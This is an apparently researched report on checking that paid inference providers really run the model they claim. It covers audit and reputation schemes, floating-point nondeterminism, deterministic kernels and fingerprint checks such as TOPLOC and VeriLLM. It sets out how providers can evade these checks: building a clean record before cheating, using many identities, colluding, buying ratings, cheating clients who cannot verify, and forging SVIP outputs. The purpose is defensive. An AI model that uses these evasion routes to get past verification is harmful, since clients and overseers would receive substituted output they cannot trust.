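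Sarmenta simulated 200 machines, a fifth of them cheating, with a target of one wrong result in a million. Compared with unchecked work, credibility-based voting took about three times as long, and he calculated that plain majority voting would take about 32 times as long.

Multiplying the credibilities assumes that machines fail independently, which isn't true of providers that run the same 4-bit copy of a model.

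### BOINC checks proven machines less often

BOINC, a widely used platform for volunteer computing, normally sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree. This at least halves the useful capacity. The paper *BOINC* (2019) explains how adaptive replication recovers most of the loss. The server counts how many results in a row from each machine have passed comparison. Once the count exceeds a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that machine's jobs, and the probability of duplication falls towards zero as the count rises. It keeps a separate count for each version of a program because some computers are reliable on their main processor but not on their graphics chip.

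In *Probabilistic Byzantine Tolerance for Cloud Computing*, Arantes, Friedman and colleagues give the numbers for an older version of the rule, which used an estimated error rate, E. E starts at 0.1. Each correct duplicated result multiplies it by 0.95, and each incorrect one adds 0.1. While E is above 0.05, the server doesn't trust the machine at all. Below that, it trusts the machine with probability 1 − √(E/0.05).

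A new machine therefore needs 14 correct results in a row before the server trusts it even occasionally, and 104 before the server trusts it 90% of the time. A single wrong result raises E to at least 0.1, the value newcomers start with, so the machine gains nothing by returning under a new name. But its only penalty is losing its record. That penalty may be enough for volunteers, who mostly want to help and are rewarded with public credit, but a paid provider could have saved a lot of money by cheating before the server caught a wrong result.

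### When correct results become stable

*Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing* (Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2018) models what happens when providers respond to the incentives. In the model, altruistic providers always compute honestly and malicious ones always return a wrong answer. Rational providers start with some probability of cheating, then raise or lower it depending on whether their last choice paid as much as they hoped.

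In each round, the verifier sends one task to all the providers. With some probability, it audits the round by computing the task itself, then pays the honest providers and may fine the others. Otherwise, it accepts the answer whose supporters have the most total reputation and pays only them. After an audit, the verifier raises the audit probability if the cheaters held more than a set share of the total reputation and lowers it if they held less, but never below a minimum.

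They compared four ways to calculate reputation. The linear rule is roughly the share of audits passed. The exponential rule multiplies reputation by a constant, one half in their simulations, at each failed audit and never raises it again. The other two are modelled on BOINC's older error rate and its newer count of consecutive successes, with audits in place of duplicated jobs. The newer rule gives a reputation of zero until a provider has passed ten audits in a row, and then 1 minus 1 divided by the length of the run. Their formulas give these values for a provider that passes 20 audits, fails one and passes 20 more:

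| Rule | After 20 passes | After the failure | After 20 more passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older BOINC rule | 0.15 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Newer BOINC rule | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

The goal is what they call eventual correctness, which means that from some round onwards the verifier always gets the right answer while auditing at the minimum rate. They prove that this happens if three conditions hold. First, at least one provider is altruistic or rational. Second, the payment covers every rational provider's computing cost plus the profit it hopes for. Third, under the reputation rule, repeated audits let honest providers overtake cheaters by any required margin within a limited number of rounds, and a group that is ahead stays ahead when everyone passes an audit. Only the exponential rule has both of these properties in full.

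The newer BOINC rule lacks the second property. Suppose one provider has passed ten audits in a row and eight others have each passed nine. The first has a reputation of 0.9 and the others have zero. After everyone passes one more audit, the eight have a combined reputation of 7.2 and can outvote the first. If they cheat in the next round, the verifier will accept their answer unless it happens to audit that round.

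In simulations with nine providers, all four rules worked when the verifier paid every rational provider enough. Without any reputation rule, the verifier had to audit every round when most providers were malicious. When all providers were rational, reputation added little, and a version without it settled slightly sooner. When the verifier paid only one rational provider enough, only the exponential rule succeeded.

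The proof also requires a minimum audit rate above zero. If the verifier stops auditing while cheaters hold most of the reputation, their wrong answers win every vote and earn payment, so the rational ones learn to keep cheating. Reputations change only through audits, so the system can never recover.

### What a market's scores measure

A router that chooses between AI providers can measure their speed, prices and failure rates from ordinary traffic, but measuring correctness takes extra work. Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2016), in *Internet Computing*, keep two scores for this reason. Responsiveness is roughly the share of requests that a provider answers in time, and truthfulness is based on audits of the provider. The verifier chooses providers by the product of the two scores, but weighs their answers by truthfulness alone.

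Multiplication can still favour the wrong provider. A provider that always replies but fails half its audits scores about 0.5 under the linear rule, the same as an honest provider that is offline half the time. A router that ranks providers only on speed and price may even reward cheating, since a smaller or more heavily quantized model is usually faster and cheaper to run.

The scores described so far leave different kinds of cheating undetected:

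| Score | What it measures | Who can still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | Whether an answer arrives | A provider serving any other model |
| Speed | How soon it arrives | A provider serving a smaller model |
| Schema accuracy | Whether tool calls fit the format | A provider serving another model with guided encoding |
| Similarity to the official API or to other nodes | Whether behaviour on test requests looks normal | A provider that recognises the tests |
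| Passed reruns of random tasks | Whether past work was correct | A provider that cheats rarely or starts later |

Moonshot AI's vendor tests supply the third score and one version of the fourth, and Yuan and colleagues' outlier test for the Gaia network supplies another version of the fourth. A market can act on such scores by sending a provider less work, cutting its stake or removing it, as OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, has done with some providers. The effect of these penalties depends on which score is used. For example, removing the slowest providers makes a market faster but does not make its answers more faithful.

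### Building a good record and then cheating

Sarmenta's bound assumes that a cheater returns bad results at a constant rate s. If a provider works honestly through 92 checks and then starts cheating on everything, every later result is bad despite its perfect record. Sarmenta saw this problem and suggested limiting how much credibility a machine can build up from passed checks.

BOINC checks proven machines less and less often, which makes this strategy more attractive. A provider that starts cheating on every task delivers an average of 100 bad results by its first failed check if the checking rate has fallen to 1%, and 1,000 if it has fallen to 0.1%. A permanent minimum checking rate limits the average number of bad results, but the verifier must then keep checking providers that have been honest for years.

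Christoforou and colleagues simulated a sudden change by making five of nine rational providers malicious at round 500. The system recovered within a few hundred rounds under all four rules. At their minimum audit rate of 1%, the verifier waits 100 rounds on average for the first audit that could expose the change. Recovery took longer under the exponential rule than under the linear one because the providers who stayed honest couldn't regain the reputation they had lost early on. But the verifier had to audit much more often during recovery under the linear rule.

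Whether a good record deters a provider from cheating depends on how much future business it expects. Suppose the fee is 1, honest work costs 0.9 and cheating saves 0.5. At a checking rate of 1%, a provider that cheats on every task makes an average profit of about 59 before the verifier bans it. An honest provider makes 0.1 per task, so it needs 590 tasks to make as much. A provider that plans to shut down before then does better by cheating. If the minimum checking rate is 5%, an honest provider needs only 110 tasks to match the cheater's profit. A stake still deters a provider that is about to leave, as long as the network holds the stake until the last checks are complete.

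The network can also increase a provider's traffic slowly, which limits how many bad answers the provider can deliver between failing a check and being removed. But an honest new company that opens with a thousand chips has to leave most of them idle while its record grows.

### Starting again under a new name

Blacklisting works only if the cheater can't come back. If new accounts are free, a cheater can do one bad task, leave and return under a new identity. Checks then have almost no effect, because hardly any identity lasts long enough to fail one. By Sarmenta's estimate, if a fraction f of workers cheat, a fraction q of tasks are checks and cheaters leave after l tasks, the error rate can reach about f/(ql), though it can't exceed f. With f = 20%, q = 5% and l = 40, the error rate can reach about 10%.

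His remedy was to lower a machine's credibility to 1 − f/k when bans can't be enforced. A machine then needs 200 passed checks instead of 92 to reach 99.9% credibility, or about 4,000 tasks at a check rate of q = 5%. Honest newcomers' probation also more than doubles, because other people can open accounts freely.

A network can instead charge for new identities. To deter a provider that cheats on every task until its first failed check, the charge must be about 49 fees, the stake calculated earlier for q = 1%. If the charge is a refundable deposit, an honest provider loses only the use of its money while the network holds it. If the charge isn't refundable, a provider that makes a profit of 0.1 fees per task has to complete 490 tasks to recover it.

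Domingues, who wrote a doctoral thesis on computing on volunteers' desktop machines, proposes admitting machines by invitation and combining this with credit rewards to attract more trustworthy volunteers. This favours newcomers who already know a member. Requiring verified addresses and telephone numbers would also make it harder for dishonest volunteers to return, but it would put off honest people who value their privacy.

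The project can also keep sending work to a cheater it has caught and ignore the results, without telling the cheater. The cheater then has no reason to change its name. This is practical when the work is free, but an inference network would have to keep paying for answers it discarded, or the provider would notice that the payments had stopped.

### Many identities with one owner

An owner can also run many accounts at the same time. With discarding, each account can get an average of about 7.4 bad results past the checks at q = 5%, whether it does a thousand tasks or a million. An owner who splits the same traffic between 100 accounts can therefore get about 740 through. The remedy is to scale deposits and checks with the amount of work each account handles. A large fixed deposit for every account would also discourage splitting, but it would shut out small honest providers.

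Multiple identities also undermine duplication. Einstein@Home, which searches for pulsars on volunteers' computers, sends copies of a job to machines with different owners, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013). But the scheduler would treat one person with two accounts as two owners, so it could send both copies to that person.

Colluders can stay hidden by lying only when they hold every copy of a task, but Arantes and colleagues point out that this forces them to do a lot of honest work. If colluders control a tenth of the machines and the scheduler sends each task to four machines at random, a colluder that receives a task has a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other three are colluders too. On average, it therefore does 999 tasks honestly for each one it can falsify. Arantes and colleagues conclude that such colluders do more good than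 harm on problems that can tolerate an occasional wrong result.

Reputation weakens this protection. Suppose the scheduler must keep the chance that every machine given a task returns a wrong answer to at most 1 in 10,000. If it estimates that each machine is wrong 10% of the time, it sends four copies. If good records lower that estimate to 1%, it sends two. With two copies, the same ring holds every copy of 1% of all tasks, up from 0.01% with four, and a colluder has to do only nine tasks honestly for each one it falsifies.

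Some schedulers send out the copies at different times, which makes it harder for colluders to agree on an answer. Others look for groups of machines that agree suspiciously often. Silaghi et al. found that their method of identifying colluders could be quite effective in simulations where honest machines were the majority.

### Buying good ratings

Some reputations come from customer ratings instead of checks, and a provider can be its own customer. If a network keeps 5% of each fee, a provider can give itself 1,000 perfect ratings at a net cost of 50 fees, without running the model. It can also leave bad ratings for its competitors. Even honest ratings mostly reflect speed and how good the answers look.

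The volunteer systems avoid this by basing reputation only on comparisons that the server arranges. A network without a trusted server needs other providers to do the checking, and they can collude too. VeriLLM, by Wang and colleagues, draws a small committee of verifiers at random for each check. Colluders may happen to fill a committee, so the protocol allows an appeal to a second randomly drawn group. Wang and colleagues find that allowing one appeal makes honest voting the only equilibrium, provided that most verifiers in the network are honest. If someone can cheaply create most of the verifiers, colluders will probably dominate the second group too.

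### Cheating only the clients who cannot check

A provider may serve the real model to a client with its own verification hardware and serve everyone else a copy that is cheaper to run. The first client's checks then all pass, and if the network publishes the results, the provider looks trustworthy to the clients it is cheating, for whom the checking rate q is zero.

The verifier therefore has to sample from every client's traffic, and requests must not reveal who sent them. A router can help by forwarding all requests through one account, though a request's contents may still identify the client. VeriLLM uses identical formats for inference and verification jobs, but this doesn't hide differences between clients. Sampling also reduces clients' privacy, because the verifier has to read any request it reruns. If some clients refuse this, a provider that knows who they are can cheat them without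 being caught.

### How good records shut out newcomers

In the second model by Christoforou and colleagues, a reputation system can fail even when everyone is honest. The verifier picks the n most reputable providers from a larger pool in each round. Under the newer BOINC rule, every provider starts with a reputation of zero, and the first n honest providers to pass ten audits have a positive reputation from then on. The verifier therefore chooses them in every later round, and no other provider gets a task to build a record with.

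If all n of these providers are sometimes offline, there will eventually be a round in which none of them replies. The pool may contain an honest provider that is always online, but the verifier never calls on it. Christoforou and colleagues note that, paradoxically, this reliable provider would eventually get its chance if the part-time providers were malicious, because they would stay at zero. The concern is realistic for volunteer computing, since they cite measurements in which only about 5% of BOINC machines were available more than 80% of the time.

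The linear and exponential rules don't have this problem in their model, where one altruistic provider that is always available is enough for eventual correctness. The newer BOINC rule let through almost no wrong answers in their simulations with fully available providers. But it needed at least twice as many audits as the exponential rule, and the audits became burdensome with a pool of 99 providers.

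A network can let newcomers build a record by reserving some of its tasks for them. If it handles a million tasks a day and reserves 1% of them, about five newcomers a day can complete the 1,840 tasks needed for 92 checks at q = 5%. Checking every task given to newcomers would let more than 100 of them a day reach the same record, but the verifier would have to rerun 10,000 tasks a day instead of 500. Clients who receive newcomers' answers bear more risk than other clients, unless the network checks each answer before delivering it.

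## Why an honest rerun gives different numbers

Stakes and reputation work best when a check almost never flags honest work. The most obvious check, rerunning a request and comparing the two texts, often flags honest work. This happens even at temperature zero, because of rounding.

### The order of addition changes the sum

Language models compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. After each operation the chip rounds off whatever doesn't fit. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three numbers in FP16, a common 16-bit format:

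```
(65,504 + −65,504) + 1  =  0 + 1             =  1
65,504 + (−65,504 + 1)  =  65,504 + −65,504  =  0
```

Around 65,504, neighbouring FP16 numbers are 32 apart. FP16 can't represent −65,503, so in the second line the chip rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

A model's activations are mostly sums of thousands of products. The chips that run models, usually GPUs, divide this work among many cores. One core might add 1,000 numbers in order, or four cores might add 250 each and then add the subtotals. The two methods round at different points, so their totals can differ in the last digits.

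*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) shows that the unpredictable order in which cores finish, a common explanation for varying outputs, is mostly not the cause in inference. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would normally return the same answers.

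Other users' traffic changes between runs. A server processes many requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums for its own share of the requests. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores. The same request can therefore produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet moments, and the client can't see how busy the server was.

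### From a rounding error to a different text

A tiny change in the logits usually doesn't affect which token the model picks, because one token is clearly ahead, but it can when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two runs of the same question at temperature zero that were identical up to a certain token. At that point, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap between the two logits had moved by about 0.125, which is one rounding step for numbers between 16 and 32 in BF16, the 16-bit format used in the runs. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the texts can diverge after one flip.

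Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The most common text appeared only 78 times, so a verifier that got that text from its own rerun and required an exact match would have flagged 922 honest answers.

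When a task has a final answer, comparing only that answer reduces mismatches between honest runs. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through the serving engine SGLang at three levels of load. With a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. That is still 2.5% of the problems, and a false alarm rate near 1% is already troublesome for honest providers.

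### Other differences between honest machines

The verification method that uses the least compute, a single prefill pass over the finished text, itself introduces numerical differences. Xin and colleagues point out that a server groups its sums differently when it prefills 100 tokens and then decodes 50 than when it prefills all 150.

The number of chips matters too. Large models often use tensor parallelism, which divides each matrix among several chips and then adds up their partial results. Four chips produce different partial results from eight. Yuan, Li and colleagues tried twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In BF16, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve, and the length of its answers to the same question varied by about 9,000 tokens. The extra digits in 32-bit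 arithmetic (FP32) make flips rarer but don't rule them out. With FP32, both variations disappeared on that test, but small ones remained on others.

Different chips can give different results for the same operation. Badash and colleagues multiplied two short lists of numbers whose exact product is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 returned 0.0020, and its L40S returned 0. Some chips also treat extremely small numbers as zero, while others keep them.

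The software on the chip also affects the exact numbers. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) find in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that the order of addition has the largest effect on a kernel's exact result. The precision of the subtotals also matters, and so does whether the chip rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, is closed, and these details aren't fully disclosed. A driver update can also change the bits, because the driver sometimes does the final translation into machine code.

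In mixture-of-experts models, the other requests in a batch can change the output more than rounding does. Karvonen and colleagues note that the experts a token uses can depend on what else the server is processing, for instance when each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens. Some 8-bit formats scale all the numbers in a batch together, so one user's request can also change how another's numbers are rounded.

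### Making the batch irrelevant

Batch-invariant kernels can restore exact agreement by adding up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Horace He rewrote the three operations that contain long sums: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. His matrix multiplication kernel used one configuration for every batch size and was about 20% slower than cuBLAS. The usual attention kernel divides the earlier tokens evenly among the available cores. He fixed the size of each piece instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. When he ran the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times with these kernels, all the answers were identical.

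The order must also be the same for prefill and decode. Otherwise the verifier can't check an answer by rescoring the finished text, which takes less compute than generating it again. Xin and colleagues tested this on three models, using 512 seeded answers per model at temperature 1. Rerunning each answer in other batches reproduced it bit for bit, and rescoring the finished text also gave the same bits.

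The Detent system keeps the ordinary fast kernels. Many of these are already batch-invariant, but the engine switches between them as the batch changes. Detent tunes the few values that control this choice for the expected traffic, then fixes them. The provider has to disclose these values, because a verifier using different ones can get different text. If the traffic later changes, the fixed values can make the server slower, by a factor of 4.17 in the worst case measured.

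Other designs control the batch rather than the kernels. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes their geometry. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in a fixed order and rolls back any that differ. It can be limited to selected requests, which is an advantage because in an ordinary deterministic mode, one deterministic request among eleven cut the server's throughput by 56%. But this selectivity doesn't suit spot-checks, because the provider would know which requests the verifier can check exactly. When Xin and colleagues made every request deterministic, their port of LLM-42 took 3.9 to 5.1 times as long as Detent.

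All of these systems need the verifier to have matching hardware and software. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) partly removes this requirement by arranging the additions in a fixed tree across all the chips, so the result is the same however many chips share the model.

### Making different chips agree

Gensyn's RepOps library fixes the order of operations across different kinds of chip. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains how it multiplies matrices. Each number in the result is a separate sum. The chip can compute these sums in parallel and in any order, but it must add the terms within each sum one at a time, in a fixed sequence. The 2025 version worked only in FP32 and on one GPU at a time.

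By September 2026, Gensyn had extended the RepOps library to ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs, and had used it to train a model on a cluster. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists what else had to match besides the order of addition. In general, every machine has to copy the behaviour of the least capable one. RepOps therefore always rounds twice when it multiplies and adds, even on chips that could round once, and it sets extremely small numbers to zero on every platform because Apple's GPUs do. It also computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, since different platforms' own generators give different sequences from the same seed.

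Integer sums don't depend on the order of addition. This is why Zhang and Wang's sampling protocol can use fixed-point numbers and why cryptographic proofs usually work with integer versions of models.

A verifier can also imitate the provider's chip without asking the provider to change anything. Badash and colleagues worked out how Nvidia's matrix units round and add, then reproduced multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices exactly on an ordinary processor. Yang and colleagues reimplemented cuBLAS's matrix multiplication and matched its results bit for bit on three Nvidia chips, except in cases affected by a bug in cuBLAS. Both results remove a serious obstacle, but they cover only matrix multiplication. The verifier still has to know which chip the provider used and the order in which the provider's engine ran all the other operations.

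### What exact agreement costs

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's first deterministic release, which was already faster than He's demonstration. The measurements below use different models and workloads, so the comparison is only rough.

| Source and system | What can vary without changing the result | Time relative to ordinary software |
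|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, demonstration in vLLM | Batch | 1.62× |
| LMSYS, SGLang with its two faster attention kernels | Batch | 1.24× to 1.46× |
| Xin and colleagues, deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang in 2026 | Batch | 1.67× to 10.3× |
| Xin and colleagues, Detent | Batch | 1.04× to 1.17× |
| Arun and colleagues, RepOps for inference | Batch and Nvidia GPU model | 1.58× to 3.18× |
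| Donaghy and colleagues, RepOps for training | Chip type and cluster size | 5.2× to 6.8× |

The 10.3× figure is a little misleading, because the largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. At loads the servers could sustain, the engines' own modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in two comparisons. The RepOps inference figures probably understate the slowdown in practice, since they compare FP32 with FP32 and most providers serve models in 16 bits or fewer. The training figures compare 8-bit RepOps with optimized 16-bit software. When RepOps also used 16 bits, it was 12.2 times slower on a single server.

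Large developers may be able to do better with their own kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant, deterministic kernels for both training and inference with "minimal performance overhead", but gives no overhead figure for the whole system.

These slowdowns apply to every request, including those that nobody checks, so they account for most of the extra computing that exact spot-checks require. For example, a deterministic engine that is 10% slower adds about ten times as much computing as rerunning 1% of requests.

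Support for deterministic inference in the free serving engines is usable but incomplete. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists batch invariance as a beta feature, available on recent Nvidia chips and some from AMD and Intel. The tested models include DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but none of Moonshot's Kimi models. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documents a mode that works with several attention kernels and accepts a seed for each request. Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers in this mode changed whenever another request in the batch used temperature zero or a different sampling method.

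### When a single mismatch is enough

If honest reruns give exactly the same numbers, the provider can publish a hash of the answer, or of the logits behind it, and the verifier can rerun the request and compare hashes. Hashing the logits makes the check more sensitive, because a slightly quantized model may choose the same tokens for a while but will almost certainly produce different logits.

False alarms nearly disappear with Detent. In one of Xin and colleagues' tests, none of 45,184 comparisons between its outputs showed a changed token. If those comparisons were independent, the false alarm rate is below about 1 in 15,000 with 95% confidence. A network no longer has to wait for five alarms before acting, and an honest provider's expected losses from false alarms fall almost to zero. Exactness also lets two parties find the first step where their computations differ, which some dispute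 procedures require.

A mismatch is strong evidence that the computation differed from the one declared, but it doesn't prove fraud, because an outdated driver or a faulty memory chip would also produce one. A network that slashes on the first mismatch therefore also penalizes careless maintenance, which may be reasonable if the provider has promised an exact configuration.

### Why mixed fleets rarely agree exactly

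A company that owns all its servers can make them identical, but a network of strangers' machines has to either restrict who can join or accept slower software. *EigenAI* requires all providers and verifiers in a deployment to use the same GPU model. This works, but it excludes anyone with a different chip, and everyone still has to install the same software versions.

Keeping a matching reference machine for every configuration quickly becomes expensive. Five chip types, three parallel layouts and four software versions already make 60 combinations. Many commercial providers also write their own kernels and have little reason to share them with a verifier, because they compete on speed.

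The verifier often has to take the provider's word for the configuration. If a network accepts hardware rounding differences as an excuse for a mismatch, a provider serving a quantized model can use the same excuse. Karvonen and colleagues accept that exact equality is the simplest test on a fixed system, but they expect checks across different chips and engines to still need a statistical tolerance for harmless differences.

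## Checking an answer by rerunning it with a tolerance

When honest providers' machines give slightly different numbers, a verifier can measure the difference instead of requiring an exact match. Rounding usually causes small differences and a substituted model causes large ones, so the verifier sets a threshold between them. The verifier will flag honest providers if the threshold is too strict and miss quantized models if it is too loose.

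### Why rerunning takes less work than generating

Rerunning a finished answer takes only one prefill pass. During decoding, a chip has to move the model's weights from its memory to its cores for every new token. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) explain in *TOPLOC* that this movement limits decoding speed more than the arithmetic does. In prefill, the chip moves the weights once and applies them to all the tokens.

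Estimates of the saving vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-weight model took 1,278 milliseconds to generate a 128-token answer and 33 milliseconds to rerun it, a factor of 39. Karvonen and colleagues give a factor of only three to five. One likely reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues measured the delay for each request, while a busy server decodes many requests together and moves the weights once for all of them at each step. A verifier who checks a large commercial provider should probably expect the smaller factor.

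The prefill pass gives the verifier the activations and the logits at every position. Comparing activations reveals more per token but requires the provider to send extra data, whereas the tokens are already in the answer.

### TOPLOC: fingerprints of the largest activations

TOPLOC compares the activations of the model's last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this layer produces 4,096 numbers per token, or 262 kilobytes for 32 tokens, which is a lot to send with every answer. The provider therefore records activations once every 32 tokens and keeps only the 128 largest numbers.

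Rounding errors affect large activations proportionally less than small ones, which often result from large terms nearly cancelling. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its rough size as a power of two, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. In 2,000 test answers, two honest runs agreed on the exponents of 99.5% of the 128 largest activations, but only 91.5% of all 4,096.

The provider also has to send the positions of the 128 numbers. Sending each position and value separately would take 768 bytes, so TOPLOC encodes them as a polynomial that passes through every pair. Suppose there were only two pairs, with the value 10 at position 3 and 14 at position 5. The line 2x + 4 passes through both, so the provider sends the coefficients 2 and 4. The verifier reruns the answer and finds the positions of its own largest activations. If they are also 3 and 5, the formula returns 10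 and 14. If one of them is 8, the formula returns 20, which is unrelated to the provider's activation at that position, so the comparison will probably fail there.

The real polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. The provider computes it using modular arithmetic on integers, which avoids new rounding errors, and sends the modulus along with the coefficients. Together they take 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth the size of the original data.

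The verifier then counts how many of the 128 exponents differ and looks at the mantissas where the exponents agree. For models running in BF16, it rejects the answer if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mean mantissa difference exceeds 10 or the median exceeds 8. Ong and colleagues report these results:

| What differed between provider and verifier | Mismatched exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
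| GPU type, number of GPUs or attention kernel | at most 28 |
| A hidden instruction to always praise tacos | at least 67 |
| A hidden instruction to avoid talking about poverty | at least 74 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but it set its thresholds after examining the differences between honest runs, so the absence of false alarms isn't surprising. The wide gap between honest runs and runs with changed prompts or models is better evidence.

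TOPLOC could also distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit computation, but hardly any provider sells 32-bit inference, and the cheats that save money use 8 bits or fewer. For 8-bit inference the margin was small, and Ong and colleagues expected to detect it reliably only when both sides used the same hardware setup and attention kernel. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold, meant to work for every model, misses small changes such as quantization. When they fitted a separate threshold for each model and type of cheating, they could detect 4-bit quantization within a few tokens from the same fingerprints. The weakness is therefore mostly in the threshold, which a verifier can fix by calibrating it for each model.

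Ong and colleagues expect minor prompt edits and light fine-tuning to be much harder to detect than a new model. This matters for cases like the intrusion at Prime Intellect, where the substituted model was a modified copy of the genuine one. A malicious client can also search for prompts that cause many cancellations early in the computation, so that an honest provider fails the check. In a network that slashes stakes, this could cost the provider money.

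TOPLOC has been in practical use since 2025. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a reasoning model on text that untrusted machines generated. Validators used TOPLOC to check randomly chosen batches up to 100 times faster than the machines had produced them, and ran separate checks on the sampling and the data.

### Activation-DiFR: random projections

Activation-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations differently. The provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, with a few rows and thousands of columns. If a is the provider's list of activations and b the verifier's, they compute:

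```
provider sends      f = P × a
verifier computes   g = P × b
score               = length of (f − g)
```

Each number in f is a weighted sum of all the activations, so a change anywhere in the layer affects it. Random projections like this roughly preserve distances (the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma), so if a and b are far apart, f and g almost certainly are too, even though the provider might send only 8 numbers instead of 4,096.

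Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen batch of bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen batch of honest output. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens.

A harder test was to detect 8-bit storage of the KV cache, the data that the attention mechanism keeps about earlier tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, Activation-DiFR needed about 16 tokens to detect it. In most settings, it matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 25% to 75% less data. When the provider used A100 chips and the verifier used H200s, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32. When both used H200s, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token.

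### VeriLLM: splitting the rerun among strangers

These fingerprints are useful only to someone who can run the whole model and whom everyone trusts to do it honestly. VeriLLM, by Wang and colleagues, distributes the job among the nodes of the network. It cuts the model into segments of consecutive layers, and each group of nodes holds one segment. A check has five steps:

1. A verifiable random function picks one node in each group to generate the answer and several others to verify it.
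2. For every token, each generating node commits to the activations it passes on, using a signed Merkle root. A scheduler relays the activations and keeps a copy.
3. Each verifier receives the recorded activations that entered its segment. It runs only that segment, for all the tokens in one prefill pass.
4. The verifier commits to its own results, and only then receives the generating node's. It compares them and commits to a verdict.
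5. A new random draw picks positions in the activations. The verifiers reveal their values there, and a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) compares these with the generating node's values.

The last step is needed because a verifier that approves every answer without running the model will nearly always be right if nearly all answers are honest. To pass the random openings, the verifier needs activations that it can get only by running the model.

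Verifying by segment means no verifier has to hold the whole model, and verifiers can check all segments at the same time. The comparison allows for rounding. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090, nearly all of the 3,584 activations in a layer had the same exponent on both machines. When the Nvidia chip ran a quantized copy, about a sixth of the exponents differed. Wang and colleagues set the limit for the verifier's own comparison at 5%. They tested only this model, so the limit might not suit others.

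The paper's estimate that verification takes about 1% as much work as inference looks too low. It equates the work of verification with the prompt's share of all the tokens, but that share is 80% in the paper's own test, which used 512 tokens of prompt and 128 of answer. By the paper's measurements, one verifier takes 33 milliseconds, or 2.6% of the time it took to generate the answer, so three verifiers would take nearly 8% in total. This is still far less than running every request twice.

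The committee decides by vote, so one honest verifier can overrule a dishonest committee only by submitting a zero-knowledge proof of the error, a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing else. Such proofs are still slow for large models, so in practice the protocol depends on most of the committee being honest.

A verifier can also rerun only some of the layers, as in *TensorCommitments*.

Privacy protocols offer another approach. In Wang and colleagues' VeriSplit, the client adds noise to its inputs before sending them, removes the noise's effect from the results, and uses Merkle trees to verify part of the work. A provider that can't read its inputs also can't tell a test from a real request, so the client could hide inputs with known results among the real ones. But VeriSplit's own check relies on ordinary cryptographic hashes, and Ong and colleagues point out that these fail as soon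 as honest machines round differently.

### SVIP: a secret test for clients who can't rerun the model

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that a client can run on an ordinary computer. The check relies on a platform that connects clients with providers and trains several small neural networks for each large model. These networks learn a task that is easy to solve with the genuine model's activations and hard without them.

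The platform gives the client a secret string of 48 bits and gives the provider only a scrambled version of it. The provider runs the requested model on the prompt, then feeds the last layer's activations and the scrambled secret into one of the small networks. The provider sends the client this network's output, about 4 kilobytes, along with the answer. The client uses a second network to turn the output into a list of 128 numbers, and a third to compute the list that the prompt and the secret should produce. The client accepts the answer if the two lists are close enough.

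If there were no secret, a provider could work out the expected list and search for a result that produces it, without running any language model. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against a version without one.

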